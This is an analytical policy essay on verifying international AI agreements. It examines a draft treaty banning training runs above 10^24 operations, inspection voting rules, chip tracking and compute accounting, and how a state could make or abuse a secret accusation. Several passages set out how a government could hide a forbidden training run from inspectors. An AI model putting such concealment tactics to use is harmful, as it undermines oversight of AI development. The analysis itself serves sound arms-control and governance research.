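Signs like these may justify blocking an account, but they are weaker evidence of who is behind it. The advisory itself says that the Chinese companies used middlemen, known as "transfer stations", to get around geographic restrictions and make their requests harder to trace. The claim that the Chinese government knew is separate, and customer records could hardly establish it, so the agencies presumably relied on intelligence. The American companies are also the alleged victims and compete with the companies they accuse. If the agencies worked from the same records as OpenAI and Anthropic, their agreement with the two companies adds little evidence.

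China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (Xinhua, 2026). The ministry said distillation was common practice and that some American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States suppressed Chinese companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation".

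The ministry has a strong legal case, because the advisory accuses the companies of breaking American firms' terms of use, which are private contracts, and identifies no promise by China to the United States. The ministry is less convincing on the facts, because it spends more of its reply defending distillation than denying that the companies did it. The accusation looks specific enough not to be frivolous.

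It is harder to tell whether the US accusation was a pretext. Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that American lawmakers were already considering penalties for Chinese companies that copied models, so the accusation could serve a policy that some officials wanted anyway. But it did not stop the two governments from agreeing on their AI dialogue less than three weeks later. A neutral investigator would want to compare the American companies' records with the Chinese companies' training data, but no international body has that job.

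### A draft ban on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with a procedure for accusations. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, a threat to human survival. They admit the political will for such a treaty does not exist and present the text as an illustration.

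The draft limits training, the computation that produces an AI model. It bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring. Owners must also keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility their government has declared. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

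Numbers like these leave less to argue about than the IAEA's undefined "non-compliance", an advantage that Scher and colleagues claim for them. But Article II adds that unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A government that trained an oversized weather model without permission would therefore be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This presumption stops a violator from using an innocent explanation as cover, but it also lets a dishonest accuser present a lapse in paperwork as a threat to humanity.

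The treaty's technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would depend mainly on the parties' own intelligence services to find secret projects. Article X allows parties to use satellites, intercepted signals and cyber operations, within international law. Scher and colleagues reason that governments will watch one another anyway, and that giving an international body enough intelligence capability to find secret projects itself would be unprecedented.

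Article X also protects whistleblowers who "in good faith" provide credible information about a violation. Governments may not retaliate against them or their families, and must offer them asylum. Non-disclosure agreements cannot bar them from providing this information. The articles on inspections and disputes contain no similar test of good faith for governments that make accusations.

Another clause in Article X undermines these protections. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives and may not "filter or withhold" any of it. Suppose a Chinese engineer reports a hidden training run in China. The body has to protect the engineer's identity, but it also has to send the report to Beijing, where the details may be enough to identify the source. It would have to send Beijing an American intelligence report about China too. Any accuser with a source to protect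 would then have good reason to bypass the technical body. Scher and colleagues want intelligence services to trust the body with their secrets, so the draft needs an exception that lets the body withhold information about a suspected breach from the country suspected of it.

### One member can stop an inspection

Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), but the voting rules differ. A CWC inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote to stop it, whereas the draft agreement requires every member of its Executive Council to approve an inspection. The first members of that council would be the United States and China.

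| | CWC | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a request | A "concern", with appropriate information | "Credible information" |
| Votes | 31 of 41 members can stop it | Any one member can stop it |
| If the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| The accused's vote on the inspection | None | Articles III and X do not remove it |
| Time limit for the council | 12 hours | None in Article X |
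| Access to the site | Within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival | Within 24 hours of the council's call |
| Inspectors | Technical secretariat | A team that accuser and accused both approve |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each party's territory |
| Penalty for a baseless request | Perhaps part of the cost, after a finding of abuse | None in Articles III and X–XII |

Neither Article III, which sets up the council, nor Articles X to XII, which cover inspections and disputes, require an accused member to stand aside. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections of themselves and their allies. Only a country that neither wanted to protect could be inspected against its will, and the two might well agree to inspect such a country on thin evidence.

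This rule would stop nearly every request against the two leading AI powers, whether frivolous, abusive or well-founded. Adding members to the council, which the draft allows, would make approval even harder. If each member had a 90 per cent chance of approving a well-founded request and decided independently, a council of two would approve 81 per cent of such requests, a council of five 59 per cent, and a council of ten 35 per cent.

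Once the council has approved an inspection, the draft is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accused party must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from other parties may search people and vehicles leaving it. But an accused party that sits on the council learns of the request while the council is still considering it, and Article X sets no deadline for the decision. That party could delay the decision by repeatedly asking for more information, clear out the building in the meantime, and then vote for the inspection.

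The limit of 20 inspections a year mainly protects countries outside the council from harassment, since the United States and China can each refuse every inspection. Requiring both sides to approve the inspectors makes it harder to send a spy, but it also lets the accused country stall by rejecting names. Under the draft, the technical body is meant to have an agreed list ready, which would prevent such stalling.

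Scher and colleagues' notes on Article X do not explain why they changed the CWC's rule. Elsewhere they argue that an AI agreement cannot work without the United States and China and must accommodate both countries' interests. They also argue that a small council can act faster. China might well insist on a veto. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), said that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. American officials would probably be just as reluctant to admit inspectors on the basis of a Chinese accusation alone.

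The veto would also do less harm at declared sites, where American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval for every training run above 10²² operations, regardless of the council's view. But a government that wanted to cheat would have strong reason to use an undeclared site, where the council's consent matters most.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate with verification as a sign of a violation, or as a breach in itself. The draft does neither when a member votes against an inspection. Barring the accused member from voting would not work in a council of two, because only the accuser would be left to vote. That rule would need a larger council or a decision-maker other than the two rivals.

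### Disputes, and force without a vote

Article XI lets any party raise a concern about another, including that it has misused force. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council. If the council finds a violation, it may demand more monitoring, make the accused give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

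Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions, which presumably include a finding of breach. If so, neither the United States nor China could be found in violation unless it voted against itself. Article XI does not provide a court that could make the finding instead.

Article XII lets a party take Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. It may do so without the council's prior approval if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The draft calls such actions a last resort and, outside emergencies, expects a party to try milder steps first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But the party that wants to act decides for itself whether the evidence is credible and whether there is an emergency, so the United States could bomb a Chinese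 data centre without the consent it would need from China to inspect one.

Article XII of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues forbids parties to use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. The acting party must publicly state its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The explicit ban on pretexts would close a gap that the ICJ found in the Genocide Convention, where a false accusation made in bad faith did not in itself break the treaty.

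The ban would still be hard to apply, because the public statement does not have to include evidence and motive would be even harder to infer from the action than in an ordinary war. A government that wants to ruin a rival's AI industry would choose much the same targets as one that sincerely fears superintelligence, since both would go after the chips.

The council reviews each Protective Action afterwards. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same penalties as for any other violation, which are much heavier than any in the CWC's inspection article. But if the finding needs consensus, an attacker on the council could block it. The other parties also promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the article's requirements, but the draft names no neutral body to decide whether an action meets them.

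Scher and colleagues defend the article as a deterrent. They argue that governments that understood the danger would use force as a last resort whatever the treaty said, and that stating this in the treaty makes the threat clearer and allows limits on it. They hope the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they act.

The precedents cited include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. They show that governments do use force in this way, but both also damaged inspections. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Because inspections are subject to a veto, force might be the only strong measure a government could take alone after receiving an alarming tip about a rival, so it is very important to be able to check such a tip.

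### Confirming a tip about a hidden training run

The draft's limits imply roughly how large a secret project would have to be. The estimates in the table below use Scher and colleagues' figures for the H100 and assume that the chips run at half their rated speed.

| Hidden H100 chips | Cost in 2025 | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 11 kilowatts | 4 years |
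| 160 | $5 million | 110 kilowatts | 5 months |
| 1,600 | $50 million | 1.1 megawatts | 15 days |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 7 megawatts | 2 days |

If the accuser waits the full five days for an explanation and inspectors get in a day later, a site with 1,600 chips would have finished about 40 per cent of a forbidden run by then, even if the council took no time to decide. A site with 10,000 chips would have finished the whole run long before.

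Larger sites are also easier to find. According to Scher and colleagues, data centres with more than 10,000 H100s usually take up a lot of land, need visible electrical equipment and give off heat that satellites can detect. A site with 1,600 chips would use about as much electricity as 1,600 American homes, a load that an ordinary factory could easily hide.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking AI chips instead of relying on finding secret buildings. Few companies make these chips, and sales leave records. Investigators could compare the number of chips sold to buyers in a country with the number inspectors had counted at its declared sites. If 5,000 were missing, the cause might be smuggling or bad bookkeeping, but the gap would make a tip about a secret site look more credible, and the buyers' names would suggest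 where to search.

An on-site check could then settle the matter quickly, because servers and their cooling equipment are easy to recognize from inside a building. Under the draft, an undeclared group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s is itself a breach, so inspectors would not have to establish what the chips had been doing. This is one of the draft's best features, because the owners could delete the trained model and its records long before inspectors arrived, but it does not help if they have also had time to remove the chips.

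If the tip instead concerns a declared data centre, everyone already knows the chips are there, and the question is what they have been running. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The data centre records every job its chips perform, inspectors check the records, and both sides then see whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run.

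A single H100 running at half speed takes about 560,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, so a forbidden run of that size would use about 8 per cent of them. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s it would use less than 1 per cent, so the bookkeeping has to be ten times more precise to catch it.

Inspectors could check the records by rerunning some of the declared jobs and comparing the results. If 5 per cent of the entries were false, a random sample of 50 would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The jobs contain commercial and perhaps military secrets, so the main obstacle is finding a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

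Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could reliably identify a job when a government is trying to disguise it, even though training and everyday use can load the chips differently. Power readings might work better if inspectors could first see some of the code and learn what each type of job normally looks like.

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers of verification:

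- security features built into the chips, which would record traces of what they did;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs, backed by partial reruns;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

They think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses. If three independent layers each missed a violation 30 per cent of the time, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But the layers that rely on people may be less independent than they look. An engineer who writes to a whistleblower hotline may also be the spy behind an intelligence report, so two apparent confirmations would come from one person.

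The verification scheme is also designed for larger violations than the draft's limit implies. It covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, whereas 1,600 chips could break the draft's limit in about two weeks. Either the limit would have to rise or verification would have to cover smaller sites, which would mean more inspections and more intrusion.

| Method | What it could confirm | Readiness, according to the studies of 2024 and 2025 |
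|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | That chips are missing from declared sites | Companies hold the records, but a system to track the chips still has to be built |
| Satellite images and power lines | A large undeclared data centre | Usable now, weak against small sites |
| On-site checks | That chips are present, and how many | Usable now if the host allows entry |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff worked on | Usable now, but uncertain |
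| Chip features, data taps and power sensors | Whether the chips did what the owner declared | Some chip features exist, but none of these methods is yet secure against a determined government |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Whether the records are honest | Needs a trusted data centre and better tests |

Interviews can begin without new technology, and a training run involves many potential witnesses, from researchers to cooling technicians. Baker and colleagues warn that the value of interviews depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. The draft agreement allows a researcher's own government to oversee some interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but a researcher in a secret state project would be unlikely to confess with an official in the room.

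With the methods available in late 2026, inspectors who got inside a large undeclared data centre could probably confirm what it was. They would find it much harder to show that a forbidden run had taken place at a declared one, unless someone who had worked on the run was willing to talk.

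## The four checks applied to a secret accusation about AI

Suppose State A and State B belong to an AI agreement that, like Scher and colleagues' draft, bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires governments to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. A intercepts a phone call in which two engineers in B mention a large training run at a warehouse that B has not declared. A wants other countries to respond but will not reveal how it overheard the call.

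In the honest version, A correctly believes that the run will break the limit. In the pretextual version, A has already decided to sabotage B's data centres or press for sanctions, and it wants a justification. Here, B is training a weather model on 1,000 undeclared chips in the warehouse. The run needs approval but will stay below 10²⁴ operations, and A has cut the engineers' remark about the weather from its transcript. In both versions, other governments see a serious charge, an address, and an accuser that will not explain how it knows.

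*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) studies how states could enforce AI agreements. It leaves other researchers to work out what should trigger a response to a violation and how signatories would settle disputes. The verdicts below are this report's own reasoning, except where they cite a source.

### The run may finish first

An H100-class chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ operations in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. With 1,000 chips, the same run takes about 29 days.

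| Time after A's request | What the rules provide | Share of the run completed, 10,000 chips | Share completed, 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | The CWC council loses its power to block | 17% | 2% |
| 36 hours | Access, if a 12-hour vote comes before the draft's 24-hour deadline | 52% | 5% |
| 4 days | The CTBT council must have voted | Finished | 14% |
| 5 days | The draft's deadline for an explanation, and roughly the CWC's latest time for access | Finished | 17% |
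| 6 days | CTBT inspectors must have arrived | Finished | 21% |

These figures hold only if the run starts when A files its request. If the engineers were discussing a run already under way, less time remains. Lower-precision arithmetic, which Scher and colleagues assume in their own estimates, would roughly halve the run's length.

However, B may not stop at the limit. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that Meta used 16,384 H100s over 54 days to train its largest Llama 3 model. At the speed assumed here, that run would be about 30 times the limit. Inspectors who arrived on the sixth day of such a run would be too late to keep it under the limit, but they could still prevent almost nine tenths of it.

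After a training run ends, the trained model is easy to hide. Baker and colleagues note that a large model may take up terabytes, and they cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive. The operators can also wipe their records. The hardware is harder to remove, since 1,000 chips fill 125 eight-chip servers. The power supply and cooling equipment would probably remain at the site, and sales records and electricity bills would probably remain elsewhere.

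Technicians would also be witnesses, because they have to fix many faults by hand. Meta's cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in those 54 days, about one every three hours. But most of these traces show only that someone ran a large computing site. They are much weaker evidence of what it computed, so the ban on undeclared chips matters at least as much here as the limit on training.

The size of the site also affects how much A needs its intercept. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can mostly find. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A may therefore be able to point to a large site without mentioning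 the call, although the run there could finish before a council acts. A run at a smaller site would take longer and give the council more time, but the call may be A's only evidence.

Deliberate concealment weakens this rule. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Teague and colleagues found it comparatively unlikely that a state would put such a site on the seabed, because the builders would need one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world that can lay power cables, and other countries can usually track those ships. An underground site or a disguised industrial building, like B's warehouse, is more likely.

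### How each check performs

| Check | Does it work without exposing the source? | Is it fast enough? | Who could capture it? | Cost to an honest A | Effect on a pretextual A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking vote | Mostly, though A must name the site | The vote is, but access may not be | A's allies can protect a bad request | Low | Rarely stops the request, but makes it harder to justify acting without one |
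| Authorising vote, large council | Poorly, because members want proof | Not against 10,000 chips | B's allies, helped by abstainers | High | May stop the request, but not sabotage |
| Authorising vote, council of A and B | No, because B sees the request | Only to refuse | B alone | No inspection | Stops the request, but not sabotage |
| Collective finding | Only if it rests on open evidence | No, but speed matters less | Either side's allies | A may be right and get no finding | Can limit what A may claim |
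| Technical body | Yes, if it can keep secrets from B | For records and images | Governments that control its head or its work | Moderate, because A must share the recording | Best chance of exposing the edited transcript |
| Penalty | Not if A must prove its good faith | No, it comes afterwards | A's allies | High if the penalty is heavy | Little |

### Voting on the inspection

A blocking vote like the CWC's works well for A if A is honest. A names the warehouse, briefly describes its concern and cites the ban on undeclared chips, and it can probably leave out the call. The inspection then goes ahead almost automatically.

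But B can use the address to look for A's source. If only 20 people knew about the warehouse, B will investigate those 20. A can reduce this risk by finding other evidence that points to the same address before it files the accusation. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect intelligence agencies to use open sources, among others, to identify companies that look like fronts for a secret project. If such a company rents the warehouse, A could openly give that as its reason for suspecting the site. Looking for one takes time, and A can wait if B has 1,000 chips but not if it has 10,000. A could also hide which site it suspects by naming two decoys as well, but inspecting innocent sites would look like harassment.

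Slow access is a bigger problem than the vote. Under the CWC's timetable, B could finish a 10,000-chip run or load 125 servers onto lorries before inspectors entered the building. An AI agreement that adopted the CWC's vote would also need the draft's 24-hour deadline for access and its searches of people and vehicles leaving the site.

Under a blocking vote, A's request would also go through if its accusation were a pretext. But a government that wants grounds for sabotage may not want an inspection, because the inspectors could report that they found a weather model. It would prefer to make its accusation in a speech and then act. If inspections are easy to get, other governments can ask why A did not request one, and A will have no good answer. Otherwise, A could say that the council would probably have refused.

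Under the CTBT's voting rule, A would need 30 of 51 members to approve an inspection on the basis of a recorded call that it will not play to them. Members would have little other evidence, because no worldwide network detects training runs the way seismic stations detect explosions. They would press A for details, and any detail A gave would go to all 51 delegations. If each delegation had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 per cent. If A withheld the details, many members might abstain, which would have the same effect as voting against the inspection because it needs 30 votes in favour.

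This rule is better at stopping A's request when the accusation is a pretext, because members who distrust A need only stay silent. But a powerful A can bargain for votes, and losing the vote would not stop it from carrying out sabotage. A could even present the result as proof that the council protects violators and that A had to act alone.

If A and B are the only two council members, as the United States and China would be at first under the draft, B sees the request and votes against it whether or not A is honest. The vote therefore gives other governments no information about A's good faith. When the accused is a third country, the other council member is the only check on A, and A could win that member's vote by promising to support one of its requests later.

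### Testing the evidence and judging the breach

A technical body can do some of its work without the intercept. It could compare chip sales with declared sites, study satellite images and ask B's power company for records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips could fill a thousand warehouses like B's, so a gap in the records cannot confirm that there are chips at a particular address.

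If A's accusation were a pretext, the body could test it best by asking for the full recording. A summary would hide the cut, just as a summary of the Niger papers would have hidden the forgery. Staff might also miss the cut in an edited recording, so they should ask for the original file and say publicly if A refused.

The honest A could share its recording only if the body could keep it from B, and the draft would not let the body do that if B were the United States or China. As a council member, B could also obstruct the follow-up by vetoing the body's decisions. The council can recall the body's Director-General, but presumably only with both members' consent. That gives the Director-General some protection from A, but it would not stop B from vetoing the body's decisions.

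A collective finding can come later, because other governments would use it to decide whether to treat B as a violator. The greater risk is that members would accept the intercept as proof without being able to check it. If A's accusation were a pretext, A could then get its finding by lobbying.

The draft's presumption that unauthorised development aims at superintelligence adds to this risk, because A could cite a true finding about B's unapproved weather run to justify force. A finding should therefore state the breach inspectors established and leave out any presumption about its purpose.

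### Why a penalty falls on the wrong accuser

Suppose the honest A gets its inspection, but B has already emptied the warehouse, so A looks like a harasser. A could try to prove its good faith by releasing the recording of the call, but that would expose its source. A panel with security clearance could examine the recording instead. A sealed copy, deposited when A made the accusation, would show that A had not altered its evidence since. Without these protections, a heavy penalty would mainly discourage honest governments with secret sources from making accusations.

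If A's accusation is a pretext, A has little to fear from a penalty, like any state that needs only one inspection and has allies on the council. If A turns to sabotage, other countries may not be able to prove who did it. Teague and colleagues give the example of the 2022 attacks on the Nord Stream gas pipelines. Denmark, Germany and Sweden confirmed that the explosions were deliberate, but it was difficult to establish who was responsible.

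### Secret evidence may start an inspection but not support a finding

None of the checks works well by itself, and some combinations make matters worse. An authorising vote with heavy penalties would protect B from a pretextual request by A, but an honest A would have to win over a sceptical council and then risk punishment if B had moved the chips. A blocking vote with heavy penalties would get inspectors in quickly, but governments with a single secret source might not dare to ask for an inspection.

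A better combination would let secret evidence start an inspection but not support a finding, which would have to rest on what inspectors can show. It could work as follows:

1. A names the site and gives the full recording to a small panel with security clearance that answers to neither A nor B.
2. The council has 12 hours to block the inspection, and neither A nor B may vote.
3. B must open the site within 24 hours, while inspectors watch the exits.
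4. The inspectors report what they saw, measured or heard from witnesses. A gets the same report as everyone else.
5. The council bases its finding on that report. It may count an unexplained refusal of access against B, but it may not count the recording.

The panel would work while the inspectors travelled, because each day of waiting would let a 10,000-chip site complete about a third of the forbidden run. The panel could recall the inspectors if it found a forgery.

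If the accusation were honest and involved 10,000 chips, inspectors who arrived on time would find 1,250 undeclared servers and a training run about half finished. If B delayed them three more days, the run would be over, but the servers would probably still be there. Either way, the council could find that B had hidden chips, order more monitoring and make B give up the hardware. It might not be able to show that the run had passed 10²⁴ operations, and it could not undo the training once it was finished.

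With 1,000 chips, the inspectors could arrive before a tenth of the run was complete. But B might move the servers before anyone was watching the exits, leaving only cables and cooling equipment. A would then get no finding despite being right. This is the rule's main drawback, and it affects only honest accusers.

In the pretextual version, the inspectors find the weather model. The council finds that B failed to declare 1,000 chips and did not get approval for the run, and it records that the inspectors saw no sign of a run above the limit. A has a real but minor breach to cite. A may sabotage B anyway, as Israel attacked Iran the day after the IAEA's Board endorsed talks. But the inspectors' report would contradict A's account, and other governments would have less reason to join in.

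Parts of this sequence have precedents. The IAEA used secret satellite images to seek an inspection in North Korea, and in Kadi, the court based its judgment only on evidence it had seen.

Aarne and Petrie also point out that intelligence agencies have identified undeclared nuclear sites for the IAEA to investigate. Their example, the 2007 Israeli operation against the Syrian reactor, is awkward because inspectors did not reach the site until after the bombing.

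### Objections to the rule

One objection is that breaches involving software leave inspectors little to find. B could divide its run among ten warehouses with 1,000 chips each, so inspecting one would reveal only a tenth of the project. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training may let several sites of around 5,000 chips work together as one. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years, which 1,000 chips could perform in a little over three days.

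Undeclared servers breach the agreement whatever software they ran. Hiding chips in ten warehouses rather than one also takes more technicians and network connections, which gives investigators more places to look. But as fewer chips are needed, the agreement would have to cover smaller and smaller groups of them, and inspections would become harder.

The reply is much weaker for the draft's ban on certain AI research, which a few people might violate using ordinary computers. Interviews could produce testimony, but inspectors might find no physical evidence, and some violators would escape. Allowing findings based on secret evidence would catch a few more of them. But other countries could not tell an honest accusation from an invented one, and an innocent B would have no way to clear itself.

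The second objection is that an inspection can itself be espionage. If A's accusation is a pretext, A might want a floor plan of the warehouse to choose where to attack. B would remember how the United States used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. Scher and colleagues themselves say that concentrating chips in known places makes them easier to disable.

Under the proposed rule, A gets no observer and no private report, and A already knows the address. Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and read a power meter without seeing B's models. If they need to check the software, they could use tests that output only yes or no, as Baker and colleagues suggest. If that is not enough, B's own employees could read the code before any foreign inspector does. Baker and colleagues add that even a few kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm, so B would have to weigh that risk against the suspicion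 that a refusal would cause.

Finally, a great power may ignore the result. B could keep its chips after a finding, and A could carry out its sabotage without one. No voting rule can prevent this, but the result could still influence countries that supply the AI industry. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. These suppliers' governments might cut off a violator, and would have good reason to want better evidence than A's word. This pressure would be weaker against the United States, which has its own memory maker, and may weaken against China as it builds up its own chip industry.

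Scher and colleagues also mention a licensing system in which new chips would stop working unless several countries kept approving them. This could put pressure even on a great power, but it would not affect older chips in a secret warehouse. If A could withhold approval by itself, it would have a new way to harm B on a pretext.

### National verification or an international body

Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China will each insist on having their own analysts check compliance, and their draft gives each country a separate verification effort. They point out that the INF and START treaties also left verification to the parties.

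If A is one of these two powers, this approach has advantages. The intercept never has to leave A's government, so no council can leak it. A can begin checking at once. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the satellites and intelligence states relied on in the arms agreements of the early 1970s did not need the other side's cooperation. Each power also has to satisfy itself that the other is complying before it holds back its own AI development, and a foreign expert's assurance might not be enough.

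But national verification can satisfy only the government that carries it out. If A is honest, it may be certain about the warehouse and still fail to convince anyone else. If A's accusation is a pretext, this approach does not check it, because A is judging its own claim. Third parties have trouble verifying national intelligence, which Baker and colleagues list as one of its disadvantages. Other countries would have to choose between A's claim and B's denial, and a smaller country accused by either power would have no neutral body to turn to.

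An international body with its own inspectors would give other countries evidence that didn't come from A or B. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests an International AI Agency that would develop safeguard standards and carry out inspections. It says on-site inspections can be politically contentious and calls them a long-term goal, noting that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. A delay that long would almost certainly be too long for an AI agreement, because the number of chips needed for a dangerous model would keep falling in the meantime.

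The case for the international body is still stronger when an accuser wants other states to act. Intelligence services are more likely to find B's warehouse first, and A and B would keep watching each other even without a formal role in an agreement. A's own intelligence is enough for it to decide whether to stay in the agreement. But if A wants other countries to impose sanctions or accept its use of force, it should first have to let inspectors from the international body look inside the warehouse.
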